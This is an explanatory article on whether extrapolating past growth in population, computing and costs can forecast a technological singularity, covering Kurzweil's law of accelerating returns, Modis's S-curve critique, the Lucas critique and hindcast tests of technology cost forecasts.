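# Can past technological growth predict a singularity when the resources behind it have changed?

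## What is extrapolated and what counts as a resource

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological growth becomes so fast that it diverges mathematically or becomes impossible to predict. Several well-known forecasts of a singularity rely on extrapolation, which means extending a curve fitted to past data beyond the period the data cover. They use long records of growth in population, economic output, inventions and computing power. Critics object that the growth in each record came from particular resources, such as a growing population, cheap fossil energy or shrinking transistors, and that a trend may not outlast the resource that drove it. Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor and futurist, answers that new resources have repeatedly replaced old ones while the trend continued, which he attributes to a "law of accelerating returns". Some economists add that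 artificial intelligence could replace people as the input that keeps growing.

### Three senses of "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no finite value, as 1/x has none at x = 0. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the word to history in 1958, when he recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so would set off an "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, combined the two ideas in 1993. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* explains that he meant superhuman intelligence would change the world so thoroughly that people would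 have to discard their old models of it. Kurzweil uses the word for the stage he expects exponential growth in computing to bring about in 2045.

These are not the same claim. Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, a survey from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, lists nine meanings and sorts the main ones into accelerating change, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and an intelligence explosion. For a dispute about extrapolation the first of those groups is too wide, because it takes in both curves that reach infinity and curves that merely get steep. A slightly different division works better:

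- In the infinite-curve sense, some quantity such as population follows a curve that goes to infinity at a finite date.
- In the unpredictability sense, change comes so fast, or from minds so unlike ours, that nobody beforehand can forecast what follows.
- In the self-improvement sense, machine intelligence gets good enough to improve machine intelligence, and each round speeds up the next.

Sandberg notes that few people, if any, find the infinite progress implied by the infinite-curve sense of "singularity" plausible. He quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who write that such singularities are "always mathematical idealisations" that foreshadow a change of regime. He compares them with the singularities in theories of gravity, which mark where the theory stops applying. On this reading, a curve that goes to infinity in some year must stop holding by that year at the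 latest, but it doesn't show what will change.

Sandberg also points out that fitting a curve to history presupposes that the singularity would grow out of a large process already under way. An intelligence explosion or a collapse of foresight might have no such past, so he thinks historical data probably can't support or undermine either one. Old records of population and output are directly relevant to the infinite-curve sense, but they are relevant to the other two only if someone first argues that the same process leads there.

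### The claims of 2026

Several AI executives said in 2026 that the singularity had begun. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said "We're now, like, in the singularity" in a podcast episode released on 25 July. According to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), he meant that technology can now improve itself, but this is the broadcaster's interpretation and no quotation from Altman supports it. In The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, he describes AI as moving along an exponential curve with no single tipping point. Küstür (2026), in *Sam Altman “Artık tekilliğin içindeyiz” dedi*, contrasts Altman's view with the sudden, uncontrolled break of science fiction. Altman was therefore describing accelerating change, the mildest item on Sandberg's list.

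Altman's June 2025 essay, "The Gentle Singularity", is harder to classify. He wrote that humanity was past the "event horizon", the boundary of a black hole beyond which no outside observer can see, an image that fits the unpredictability sense of "singularity". But according to The Indian Express, he also forecast AI systems with novel scientific insights by 2026 and robots doing real-world tasks by 2027, so he evidently still thinks he can predict some of what is coming.

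Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, was more explicit in a lecture in Bangkok on 17 October, at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. "The singularity is here," he said, and he thought the convincing evidence had arrived that year. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* describes the feedback loop he meant, in which better AI helps researchers make discoveries, the discoveries improve technology and infrastructure, and the improved infrastructure makes still better AI possible. This is a broad version of the self-improvement sense, since human scientists still take part. Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026) relays a Reuters account that instead explains the word as AI development outpacing human control.

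In the extreme scenario Clark presented, which comes from a model by Anthropic's economists, US output grows from about $31 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030, or roughly 9% a year over four years. That would be astonishing for a rich country, but it would still be a finite growth rate.

Others gave less detail. Elon Musk posted in January that "2026 is the year of Singularity", according to Fair Observer's *Singularity and the Doomsday Clock*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in May that humanity was in the "foothills" of the singularity, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dismissed such talk as invention; both remarks appear in Știrile ProTV's *Sam Altman, CEO OpenAI*. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complains that none of the executives making the claim has defined the term. He then tries several definitions,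 including loss of human control and the end of foresight, and concludes that the world has not reached a singularity under any of them. His complaint about definitions seems right, at least for Altman and Musk. His tests are less decisive against Clark, because they apply to a singularity that has already happened and Clark claims only that one has started.

### Three growth curves

If X is the level of some quantity and X′ is the amount it gains in a year, its growth rate is X′/X. The three curves that matter here each follow from a different assumption about that rate.

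- Exponential growth: X′ = gX. The growth rate is a constant, g, and the solution is X(t) = X₀e^(gt), where X₀ is the starting level. Every doubling takes the same time, about 0.693/g.
- Hyperbolic growth: X′ = aX². The growth rate is aX, so it rises in proportion to the level. The solution is X(t) = C/(T − t), with C = 1/a and T = 1/(aX₀), and it goes to infinity when t reaches T.
- S-curve, or logistic, growth: X′ = r(K − X)X. Far below the ceiling K this looks exponential. The yearly gains are largest at half the ceiling, and after that they shrink towards nothing.

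In a simple case of hyperbolic growth, a quantity starts at level 1, growing by 0.1% a year, and its growth rate stays proportional to its level. At a constant 0.1%, it would take 693 years to double, but because the rate rises with the level, it reaches 2 in year 500. It is then growing by 0.2% a year, so the next doubling takes half as long and it reaches 4 in year 750. Each later doubling also takes half as long as the one before. The doubling times, 500 + 250 + 125 + …, add up to 1000 years, so the quantity doubles infinitely many times before year 1000.

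Here is the same case beside an exponential and an S-curve with a ceiling of 4. All three start at level 1 with growth of 0.1% a year.

| Year | Hyperbolic | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 250 | 1.33 | 1.28 | 1.27 |
| 500 | 2.00 | 1.65 | 1.57 |
| 750 | 4.00 | 2.12 | 1.90 |
| 900 | 10.00 | 2.46 | 2.10 |
| 1000 | infinite | 2.72 | 2.23 |

After 250 years the three differ by about 5%, which could easily fall within the error of rough historical estimates. By year 900 they differ greatly.

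Only the hyperbolic curve contains a date of its own. Once someone has fitted C and T to past data, T is the forecast, with no further judgement needed. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues used world population figures in this way and got a date in November 2026. An exponential curve is finite at every date. Its doubling time is constant, so every stretch looks the same after a change of scale and no year is special. An exponential forecaster therefore has to add a threshold, some level X* at which something important is supposed to happen, and a reason for choosing it. The date is then ln(X*/X₀)/g. Kurzweil's 2045 is a date of this kind. If computing power doubles every two years, a threshold that is wrong by a factor of ten shifts the date by 6.6 years.

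A hyperbolic forecast needs no threshold, but its date is sensitive to the exponent. Sandberg writes the general case as X′ = gX^φ, where φ measures how strongly growth depends on the level already reached. Growth is exponential when φ = 1 and reaches infinity in finite time for any φ above 1. With the starting rate kept at 0.1%, φ = 2 puts the singularity in year 1000, as above, φ = 1.5 in year 2000, and φ = 1.1 in year 10,000. A modest error in the exponent can therefore move the date by millennia. A small change in the equation can also determine whether a singularity occurs at all. Sandberg reports that the level stays finite forever if X′ = (1 + log X)X, but reaches infinity in finite time if the logarithm is squared.

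### What can happen to a resource

A resource here is any input whose growth or availability drives technological growth, such as people, energy, research effort, computing power or money. The formulas above don't name these resources but include their effects in the constants and the exponent. Someone who uses X′ = aX² for world population assumes that more people have more ideas, that the ideas raise output, and that the extra output feeds more people. If one of those links fails, the old values of a and the exponent no longer describe population growth.

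People can use up a resource such as oil. In 1979 the political scientist Rein Taagepera built a model that ties population to technology and to a stock of nonrenewable materials. According to Sandberg, growth in the model starts out hyperbolic, but if depletion takes effect before recycling does, population levels off and then probably declines. Sandberg adds that physical resources of every kind have an outer limit, because even settlers travelling at the speed of light could reach a volume of space that grows only with the cube of time, which exponential growth eventually outpaces. He thinks it is much less obvious that knowledge has a limit.

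A resource can also stop growing without running out, which makes the effect easy to miss. Suppose X in the worked example is the level of technology, and its growth rate has been rising because the population has risen in step with it. In year 750 the level is 4 and growth is 0.4% a year. If the population then stays constant, technology keeps growing at 0.4% a year, as fast as it ever has, but its level in year 1000 is 10.9 instead of infinite.

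People can also replace one resource with another, as coal replaced wood and transistors replaced vacuum tubes. Whether the trend continues depends on how good the substitute is and when it arrives. For exponential growth to continue, the substitute has to maintain the growth rate, while for hyperbolic growth it has to keep raising it. In a model of city growth by Luís Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and colleagues (2007), as Sandberg summarizes it, a city whose output rises more than proportionally with its size heads for a finite-time singularity but hits a resource limit first, and collapses unless an innovation lifts the limit. Each cycle is shorter than the last, so the innovations have to come ever faster. If each doubling in the worked example needed a new resource, the first resource would have to last 500 years and the tenth less than one.

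### The objection, step by step

With these terms in place, the critics' argument runs as follows.

1. A forecast of a singularity from the historical record extends past growth beyond the period the data cover.
2. Past growth had its shape because certain resources grew, or were available, in a certain way.
3. The extension is sound only if those resources go on as before, or if others replace them with at least the same effect on growth.
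4. Some of those resources no longer behave as they did.
5. The record alone does not show that adequate replacements will arrive in time.
6. Therefore the record alone does not support the forecast.

Most of the argument is about premises 4 and 5. Premise 4 is an empirical claim that needs to be checked separately for each resource, because evidence that people have stopped adding to a resource doesn't show that they have exhausted it. Kurzweil can accept premise 4, but he rejects premise 5 because he sees the record as largely one of replacements, and he extrapolates their regularity. Economists who expect AI to stand in for human researchers can accept both premises and then bring in evidence from outside the record about what machines can do and how cheaply anyone can copy them.

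That second reply shows how narrow the conclusion is. Even if the critics are right at every step, an intelligence explosion could still happen for reasons that don't show up in past population or output. People who expect one would then have to base their case on how AI systems work and what they cost, rather than on the long acceleration of past growth.

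## How Kurzweil argues from past trends to a singularity

Kurzweil bases his case on the record of past growth, though he relies on some parts of it much more than others. He uses "singularity" in the unpredictability sense. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, compares the event to a black hole's event horizon, where density is still finite, and says that "discussions of infinity are not relevant". In his account, growth stays exponential, but later doublings matter more. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists took an interest. Ten years later, three doublings from 10 million nodes had far larger effects.

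### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution and argues that both speed up for the same reason.

1. People use the methods that one stage of technology produces to build the next stage, as engineers use computers to design better computers. The rate of progress therefore rises.
2. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on developing it, and the rate rises faster still.
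3. Any one method of doing a job, which he calls a paradigm, follows an S-curve and levels off as its potential runs out.
4. As the limit comes into view, the pressure to find a successor grows.
5. The successor begins an S-curve of its own, and the chain of S-curves forms a lasting exponential.

A small model in the essay covers the feedback from better tools and from rising spending. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the stock of knowledge about building computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Together these give W′ = cW, which is ordinary exponential growth. He then adds total spending on computers, N, which grows exponentially too, and makes the growth of knowledge proportional to N times V. Now W′ = cNW, so the growth rate is cN and itself grows exponentially. He calls this "double" exponential growth.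 (The closed formula he prints for it is slightly off, because its exponent grows only with the square of time, but a true double exponential does follow from his assumptions.)

This model includes money but not people. Without growing budgets, growth would continue at a constant percentage rate instead of a rising one. The model also assumes that a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of useful knowledge. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen later disputed this assumption with his "complexity brake" argument.

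### Five paradigms of computing

The main evidence for the law is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from the whole of the twentieth century, which plots the calculations per second that $1,000 would buy. This price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time Kurzweil wrote. Five paradigms produced the rise:

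1. electromechanical calculators, like those of the 1890 US census;
2. computers built from relays, which British codebreakers used in the Second World War;
3. vacuum-tube computers, such as the one with which the broadcaster CBS predicted Eisenhower's election in 1952;
4. computers built from separate transistors, which served in the first space launches;
5. integrated circuits, the subject of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

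In a reply to a critic on the website Edge, Kurzweil explains how one of these gave way to another. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could not make them any smaller and still maintain the vacuum. Then came transistors, a different kind of device with no vacuum to maintain, so the limit on tubes did not apply to them.

A change of resource doesn't trouble Kurzweil because his theory predicts that every paradigm will run out. In 2001 he expected Moore's law to end no later than 2019. He thought three-dimensional circuits, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes, would follow it, but the leading AI chips of 2026 are still silicon.

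Kurzweil also responds to the standard comparison with rabbits in Australia, which multiplied exponentially until they ran short of food and space. He says an evolutionary process draws on two "relatively unbounded" resources. One is the order it has already built up, meaning the tools each stage provides for the next. The other is the "chaos" of its surroundings, which in technology means human ingenuity and changing markets. He accepts that matter and energy can support only so much intelligence, but thinks nobody will get near that limit this century.

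I think this redescribes the resource more than it shows that the resource is plentiful.

Order and chaos are hard to exhaust, but because they are difficult to measure, nobody can check whether their supply is growing fast enough.

Transport is an awkward case for Kurzweil's argument because cars and aircraft stopped getting much faster decades ago and no successor has restarted the trend. In Edge, he explains that communication technology now meets many of the needs that once required travel, so there is little pressure for a new paradigm. He restricts the law mainly to technologies that process information, though he has since extended it to solar power. His explanation may well be right, but he offered it after the stagnation. It also implies that a successor appears only where demand is strong enough and physics allows one. Computing has had four transitions, all successful. Even if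 each had only a 70% chance of success, all four would succeed about one time in four, and people chart computing partly because it kept improving.

### From price-performance to 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil takes the threshold for his forecast from the human brain. The 2001 essay multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which makes 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Ten billion brains, his round figure for the human race, make 2 × 10²⁶. He then fits a double exponential to the twentieth-century machines:

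log₁₀(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

The curve reaches the computing power of one human brain for $1,000 around 2023 and that of the whole human race around 2049. In 2000, its doubling time is about 1.2 years. If that doubling time had stayed constant, the curve would reach the two thresholds around 2028 and 2068 instead. In Kurzweil's model, the difference of about five years for the first threshold and almost twenty for the second comes entirely from spending that keeps growing exponentially.

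In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He expects a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that a judge could not tell it from a person in conversation. He sets the singularity at 2045, when he expects machine intelligence to be about a billion times as powerful as all human brains together. He reaffirmed both dates in his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*.

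Kurzweil acknowledges that fast hardware alone doesn't produce intelligence, so his 2029 date also depends on an argument about software. In 2006 he expected researchers to work out the principles of the brain's several hundred regions within about twenty years and then build them into computers. He thought this was manageable because the genome, which contains the brain's design, compresses to between 30 and 100 million bytes. Today's leading language models were instead developed by training on enormous amounts of text. The 2029 date could still turn out right, but not by the route he described.

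### Charts of milestones

Kurzweil's second kind of evidence covers a much longer period. A chart called "Countdown to Singularity" in his 2005 book plots how long ago major events happened, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, against the time from each event to the next. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step along an axis multiplies the number of years by ten. The points lie close to a straight line, with the intervals shrinking from two billion years between the origin of life and cells to fourteen years between the personal computer and the Web.

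Someone has to choose the events that make up a trend. In *Postscript Re* (2000), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier suspected Kurzweil of picking points to fit the curve he wanted. Lanier noted that a pessimist could start with Sputnik, go on to Apollo and the space shuttle, finish with the failed Mars missions of the 1990s, and "prove" that space exploration was winding down. Kurzweil replied on Edge that the trends get clearer as he adds more machines, and asked whether Lanier really imagined a calculator from 1901 with better price-performance than a computer from 2001. This is a good answer for computers, since anyone can look up a machine's speed and price, but it doesn't help with milestones, which have no such measure.

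The biologist PZ Myers made the same complaint about the milestones in particular, calling many of the early events arbitrary. Kurzweil's defence is another chart in the book, which combines fifteen lists of important events and shows the same straight line. But the physicist Theodore Modis had collected those lists for his own research, and he describes their weaknesses in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012). Only twelve of the fifteen were independent. One had reached him without dates, which he filled in himself, another consisted of his own guesses, and a third came from a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. The combined lists are still better evidence than a single list, but weaker than fifteen independent lists would be.

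Even independent lists could share a bias. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that change may appear to accelerate because people remember much more of the recent past than of the distant past. Modis had the same worry after an acquaintance told him that Facebook was as important as the internet, and he wondered whether anyone in a thousand years will know what Facebook was. Modis (2025) gives a partial answer in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*. The most important events probably stay in memory, and his forecasts depend mostly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for people to have forgotten any. This answer supports his forecasts better than it supports Kurzweil's chart, which is meant to show acceleration over billions of years.

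Even a perfect list would not solve a problem that Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, raised in his 2006 essay "The Singularity Is Always Near". He argued that such a chart points to "now" whenever anyone draws it. Suppose the milestones fall 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years before the chart's date. Each gap is half of the time that was left, so the points lie on a straight line, and extending the line packs infinitely many milestones into the time before that date. This is the hyperbolic curve C/(T − t) again, but von Foerster estimated T from his population figures, whereas the person who draws a milestone chart fixes T in advance by counting years back from the present. Old events cannot be used to correct this choice, because an event a million years ago sits in practically the same place whether the chart dates from 1900 or 2000.

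### What Kurzweil conceded in 2006

The blogger Kevin Drum had extended the line on the milestone chart, and Kurzweil called the extension "utterly invalid" for the reasons Kelly had given. He wrote that such charts are meant to show only that paradigm shifts have accelerated. In his view, a forecaster may extend a straight line only if time is on a linear axis and the quantity, such as price-performance, is on a logarithmic one. Even then, the forecaster must make sure that the paradigms needed to continue the trend "are available and will not saturate". Kurzweil added that a chart of shift times with a linear time axis might also qualify, and that his book contains one.

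This concedes a good deal to the critics. The milestone chart can no longer be used to date a singularity, though the billions of years of acceleration it shows may make one feel natural. The price-performance forecast now depends on successors that the forecaster has to identify. That is very nearly the critics' fifth premise, that the record alone doesn't show adequate replacements will arrive in time. In 2001 Kurzweil was bolder, writing that once we see computing as one example of a general law "we can confidently predict its continuation".

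Kurzweil doesn't think the condition weakens his argument much, since he had already discussed the candidate successors at length. But whether nanotubes or three-dimensional circuits will work is an engineering question. Four earlier successes won't make up for their failure, and even if they work, the forecast will have depended on them at least as much as on the curve.

The remaining chart, which plots shift times against linear time, supports one of his most quoted claims. He says the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring some 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. His arithmetic is roughly right, since a steady doubling every ten years gives about 15,000 years, and in the 2001 essay he adds that the doubling itself speeds up. But the unit is weak, because a "year of progress" depends on which changes someone counts as paradigm shifts,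 so this chart has the same selection problem as the milestones.

### Modis on S-curves and their ceilings

Modis goes further than Kelly and denies that lasting exponentials exist. He argues that all natural growth is logistic, so every exponential is the early part of an S-curve. If M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and α the steepness, the curve is

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

When an S-curve has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the matching exponential is higher by a fraction p/(1 − p) of the S-curve's value. At 13% of the ceiling the difference is 15%, and Modis thinks nobody could confuse the two curves from that point on. The ceiling is then about seven times the current level.

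Modis disputes Kurzweil's "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive. No point on an exponential is special, so Modis redefines the knee as the moment when growth begins to affect society seriously. He then estimates how close growth was to its ceiling at that moment in three cases. American oil production had reached about 7% of its ceiling in the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all horses. World population was at 8% of its ceiling when its rapid growth began in the nineteenth century. For Moore's law, he assumes three more doublings from 2012, which puts that year's level at 12.5% of the ceiling. Growth from the knee to the ceiling is therefore at most about fourteenfold in these cases, which he thinks is too little for a singularity.

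The fourteenfold limit is the weakest part of his case. Moore's law is one of the three examples only because he assumes where it will end, and its history contradicts the limit. Personal computers were already changing office work in 1990, and at one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip grew about 2,000-fold between then and 2012.

Early data cannot show how high an S-curve's ceiling is. Well below the ceiling M, the formula for the curve reduces to X ≈ Me^(−αt₀) × e^(αt), where t₀ is the midpoint. The data therefore determine α and the product Me^(−αt₀), but not M and t₀ separately. A curve with a ceiling ten times higher and a midpoint 2.3/α years later would look almost the same early on.

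Modis's own population curves show how much this matters. Figures for 1900 to 2009 give an S-curve that is levelling off. Figures for the past two thousand years, in coarser steps, give a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people, give or take up to 75%. He also says that this second curve is 23% complete, which would imply a ceiling nearer 26 billion, so one of the two numbers must be wrong. Later data can also mislead. In 2005 he concluded that American internet use had reached its ceiling at 72% of the population, but more than nine in ten Americans are now online.

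If the data cannot reveal a ceiling, they cannot rule out a near one either, so the exponential remains in doubt. Kurzweil and Modis agree that each paradigm has a ceiling, but they disagree about whether a chain of paradigms also has one. Modis says a chain of S-curves forms a larger S-curve, called an envelope, which also levels off. The discovery of the stable chemical elements, for example, took three centuries and came in four waves that together form one S-curve. In his model, the small curves last longest in the middle of the envelope and get shorter towards its end. Once they last only 30% as long as the longest one did, the envelope has reached 87% of its ceiling. So the shortening of paradigms that Kurzweil reads as acceleration could, on Modis's account, mean that the whole process is nearly exhausted. However, Modis doesn't fit an envelope to the price-performance of computing,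 so his argument shows only that such a ceiling is possible.

### The missing milestones

Modis also used the milestone data to make a testable forecast. He grouped 302 events into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and assumed that all 28 were equally important. Under that assumption, the change is inversely proportional to the time, so a milestone followed by the next one in half the time brought twice the change.

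He then fitted two curves to these values. The exponential predicted further milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, one every six days by 2022, and infinite change within another year. The other curve, the bell-shaped growth rate of an S-curve, predicted the next two for 2033 and 2078. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) reports finding no milestones comparable to the internet or nuclear energy in the roughly twenty years for which the exponential had predicted five.

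The forecast of a great milestone in 2015 failed, but Kurzweil had already disowned it. Modis's exponential runs over the sequence of milestones, not over calendar time. Each gap between milestones is a little under half the one before, so the curve reaches infinity on a definite date, which makes it a singularity in the infinite-curve sense. Kurzweil's date of 2045 comes from price-performance, so the absence of a great milestone in 2015 is little evidence against it.

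The count of milestones also depends on who chooses them. In his 2025 revision, Modis accepts AI as a milestone equal to the internet and dates it to 2023, ten years earlier than his own curve had predicted and fourteen years later than the exponential had. His new data set covers only human history and contains 128 events, 25 of which came from ChatGPT before he checked and edited them. From this data he forecasts the next milestone around 2050 to 2052, with longer gaps after that. But using the dates in his 2012 list, the internet came 45 years after the previous milestone, and AI came only 28 years after the internet. By his own formula, the most recent change he can measure is still an acceleration, and the decline he forecasts appears so far only in the fitted curve.

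## What an extrapolation assumes and how past extrapolations fared

Kurzweil's and Modis's curves both fit past data well, yet they forecast opposite futures. A good fit shows only that a formula summarizes what has happened. Forecasting also requires that whatever produced the data keeps working the same way. The fit can't establish this, because all the data come from before the change that critics worry about.

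### One curve, two inputs

Suppose spending on a technology grows 2.5-fold a year, and efficiency, meaning the performance that each dollar buys, doubles each year. Performance then grows 5-fold a year, doubling about every 5 months. If spending levels off while efficiency keeps doubling each year, performance doubles only every 12 months. An extrapolation of the old trend would be too high by a factor of 2.5 after one year and almost 16 after three.

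The performance series showed no sign of this beforehand, because it was a straight line on a logarithmic scale until the last day. A second industry, in which spending grew 1.25-fold and efficiency 4-fold, would have had the same line. But if its spending stopped growing, its doubling time would rise only from 5 months to 6. A forecaster can tell the two industries apart only by looking at what they spent.

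Even 12 months may be too optimistic, because the growing budgets may also have paid for the research that raised efficiency. If so, efficiency gains will slow too. A forecaster therefore needs to know how much each input contributed and whether one depended on the other. This matters for AI, where spending and efficiency have both grown quickly.

### The Lucas critique and structural breaks

In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas raised the general form of this objection against the models that governments used to plan policy. He argued that patterns in past data depend on how people make decisions under the existing policy. For example, past data showed low unemployment alongside high inflation, a pattern economists call the Phillips curve, and some inferred that a government could accept more inflation in return for less unemployment. But if a government raises inflation on purpose,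 workers and firms come to expect it and build it into wages, and the old pattern no longer holds.

The critique applies literally to spending on technology, because investors decide how much to spend based on what they expect to earn. It applies only by analogy to a physical limit, such as the smallest transistor that works. The critique does not rule out successful forecasts, since a pattern can hold for years without anyone understanding it, as long as the conditions behind it stay the same.

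The econometrician David Hendry, often working with Michael Clements, studied what happens to forecasts after a structural break, a change in the process that generates a data series. He found that the breaks that harm forecasts most are shifts in a series' average level or average growth rate. After such a shift, a model that keeps returning to the old average repeatedly misses in the same direction. Hendry's remedy is to restart the forecast from the most recent values, which limits the errors after a break but doesn't predict the next one.

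Past data can still support a forecast across a change of resource if the forecaster has at least one of these:

- an identified mechanism, which makes it possible to work out the growth rate under the new conditions;
- a known share for each input, as in the example of spending and efficiency;
- a close substitute, which does the same job at a similar cost and can grow as fast;
- a record of earlier substitutions that left the trend intact.

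The first three require evidence from outside the growth curve. Kurzweil relies mainly on the fourth, in the form of his chain of paradigms. Researchers have now tested trend forecasts on dozens of technologies, which provides a broader record.

### Forecasting costs from the past

Researchers can test a forecasting method with a hindcast, in which they fit the method to early data and compare its forecast with later data they already have. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six formulas this way on the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. For one past year after another, they fitted the formulas to the costs known by then and measured how far each formula's forecasts missed the later costs.

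Two of the formulas forecast well, with Wright's law slightly ahead of a generalized Moore's law. Under Wright's law, which comes from a 1936 study of aircraft, the cost of a unit falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production, the number of units ever made, doubles. Under the generalized Moore's law, it falls by a constant percentage each year. A third formula, which the economist William Nordhaus built by combining the two, fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the team left it out of the final comparison.

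Nagy and colleagues measured error as the logarithm of the ratio between forecast and actual cost. The square root of this error grew by about 0.025 for each further year ahead, so the error grew at an increasing rate. Using data up to 2009, they expected electricity from home solar systems to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. They thus expected a typical error of a factor of two after 11 years and about five after 21.

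Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used a slightly different method. They treat cost as a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of cost changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock. The forecast always starts from the latest cost, much as Hendry recommends. In the simplest version of the model, the expected squared error τ years ahead is proportional to

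τ + τ²/m

where m is the number of past yearly changes that go into the estimate. The first term comes from shocks that pile up over time, and the second from a poor estimate of the trend's slope. With five past changes, the typical error is about nine times as large at twenty years as at one year.

Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 such forecasts for 53 technologies, each using only six yearly observations and looking up to twenty years ahead. After they adjusted for shocks that partly carry over into the next year, the errors grew much as the formula implies. Forecasts also improved when they used more past data, up to 16 years of it. This counts against the critics, because older data would have made the forecasts worse if growth rates had changed often. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge several clear structural breaks in their data, but conclude that breaks are "not so large and so common as to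 over-ride our ability to forecast".

Their figures for transistors give an idea of how accurate a date like Kurzweil's could be. The cost of a transistor fell by about 39% a year over 38 years. For a forecast forty years ahead, the full version of the formula then gives a 95% range of nearly a factor of 400 in either direction. At that rate, costs fall by a factor of 400 in about twelve years, so if the process continued unchanged, a forecaster could predict when the cost would reach a given level to within about twelve years either way. Random shocks are a smaller source of doubt about Kurzweil's forecast than whether the process will continue and whether the level he chose means what he thinks it does.

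*Making AI Inevitable* (2025) points out that Kurzweil takes Moore's law as a template for technology in general. The hindcasts support him on the exponential shape of the curve but not on its speed. Farmer and Lafond estimate that the cost of a transistor halved about every 17 months and the cost of sequencing DNA about every 10 months. Costs took roughly six to twenty years to halve for most of the chemicals in their sample, and 35 years for American milk. Even if every technology improved exponentially, few would change the world as fast as computing.

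### The reach of the tests and the choice of technologies

Kurzweil's predicted date for the singularity, 2045, was forty years away when he published it. Farmer and Lafond limited their main test to forecasts up to twenty years ahead because few of their data series are longer. When they removed the limit, they got similar results with forecasts up to 73 years ahead, but all the forecasts beyond 34 years were of the price of American milk, the only series long enough.

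The samples also favour technologies that did well. Nagy and colleagues needed at least ten unbroken years of both cost and production figures, and a product that failed early rarely leaves such a record. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because their costs showed no statistically significant improvement. The 13 included nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen by about 14% a year, as well as crude oil, petrol and maize. Dropping them was reasonable for a paper about improving technologies, but Farmer and Lafond judged improvement from each complete series, including the years they then forecast. A real forecaster could not have known which technologies to leave out.

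The 53 technologies are also not independent tests, because almost all of them improved while world population, energy use and research were growing. A break in any of these trends would affect many technologies at once, and the effects would not average out across technologies as one industry's troubles do.

*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend extrapolation, describes a test in which Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to processors from 1970 to 2014. The transistor counts for 2014 to 2018 all fell within the predicted range, but that is only four years ahead. In a 2021 comparison covered by the same review, researchers forecast the costs of six energy technologies with expert judgement and with the formulas of Moore and Wright. Every method tended to underestimate how fast costs fell. Farmer and Lafond, by contrast, had found progress somewhat slower than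 forecast at horizons beyond eleven years. So the record doesn't show that trend forecasts are generally too optimistic.

Rejecting trends altogether isn't safer. Farmer and Lafond note that expert forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

### Time or production?

A more serious limitation for this dispute is that the hindcasts do little to show what drives progress. Under Moore's law, costs fall over time whatever anyone does, while under Wright's law they fall because people make more of a product. The two laws forecast almost equally well.

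In 1979, the engineer Devendra Sahal explained why it can be hard to tell whether cost falls with time or with cumulative production. If cost falls as e^(−mt) and cumulative production grows as e^(gt), where t is time and m and g are constants, then cost is also proportional to cumulative production raised to the power −m/g. This relationship is Wright's law. Nagy and colleagues found that production grew roughly exponentially in almost all of their 62 cases. They say their database has too few technologies with non-exponential production growth to separate the two laws.

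Moore's law and Wright's law fit the data on solar panels up to about 2013 equally well. At that time, the panels' cost was falling by about 10% a year and production was doubling about every three years. Suppose yearly production had then stayed level for twenty years. By Moore's law, the cost would still have fallen to about 14% of its 2013 value. By Wright's law, it would have fallen only to about 47%, because cumulative production would have taken longer and longer to double.

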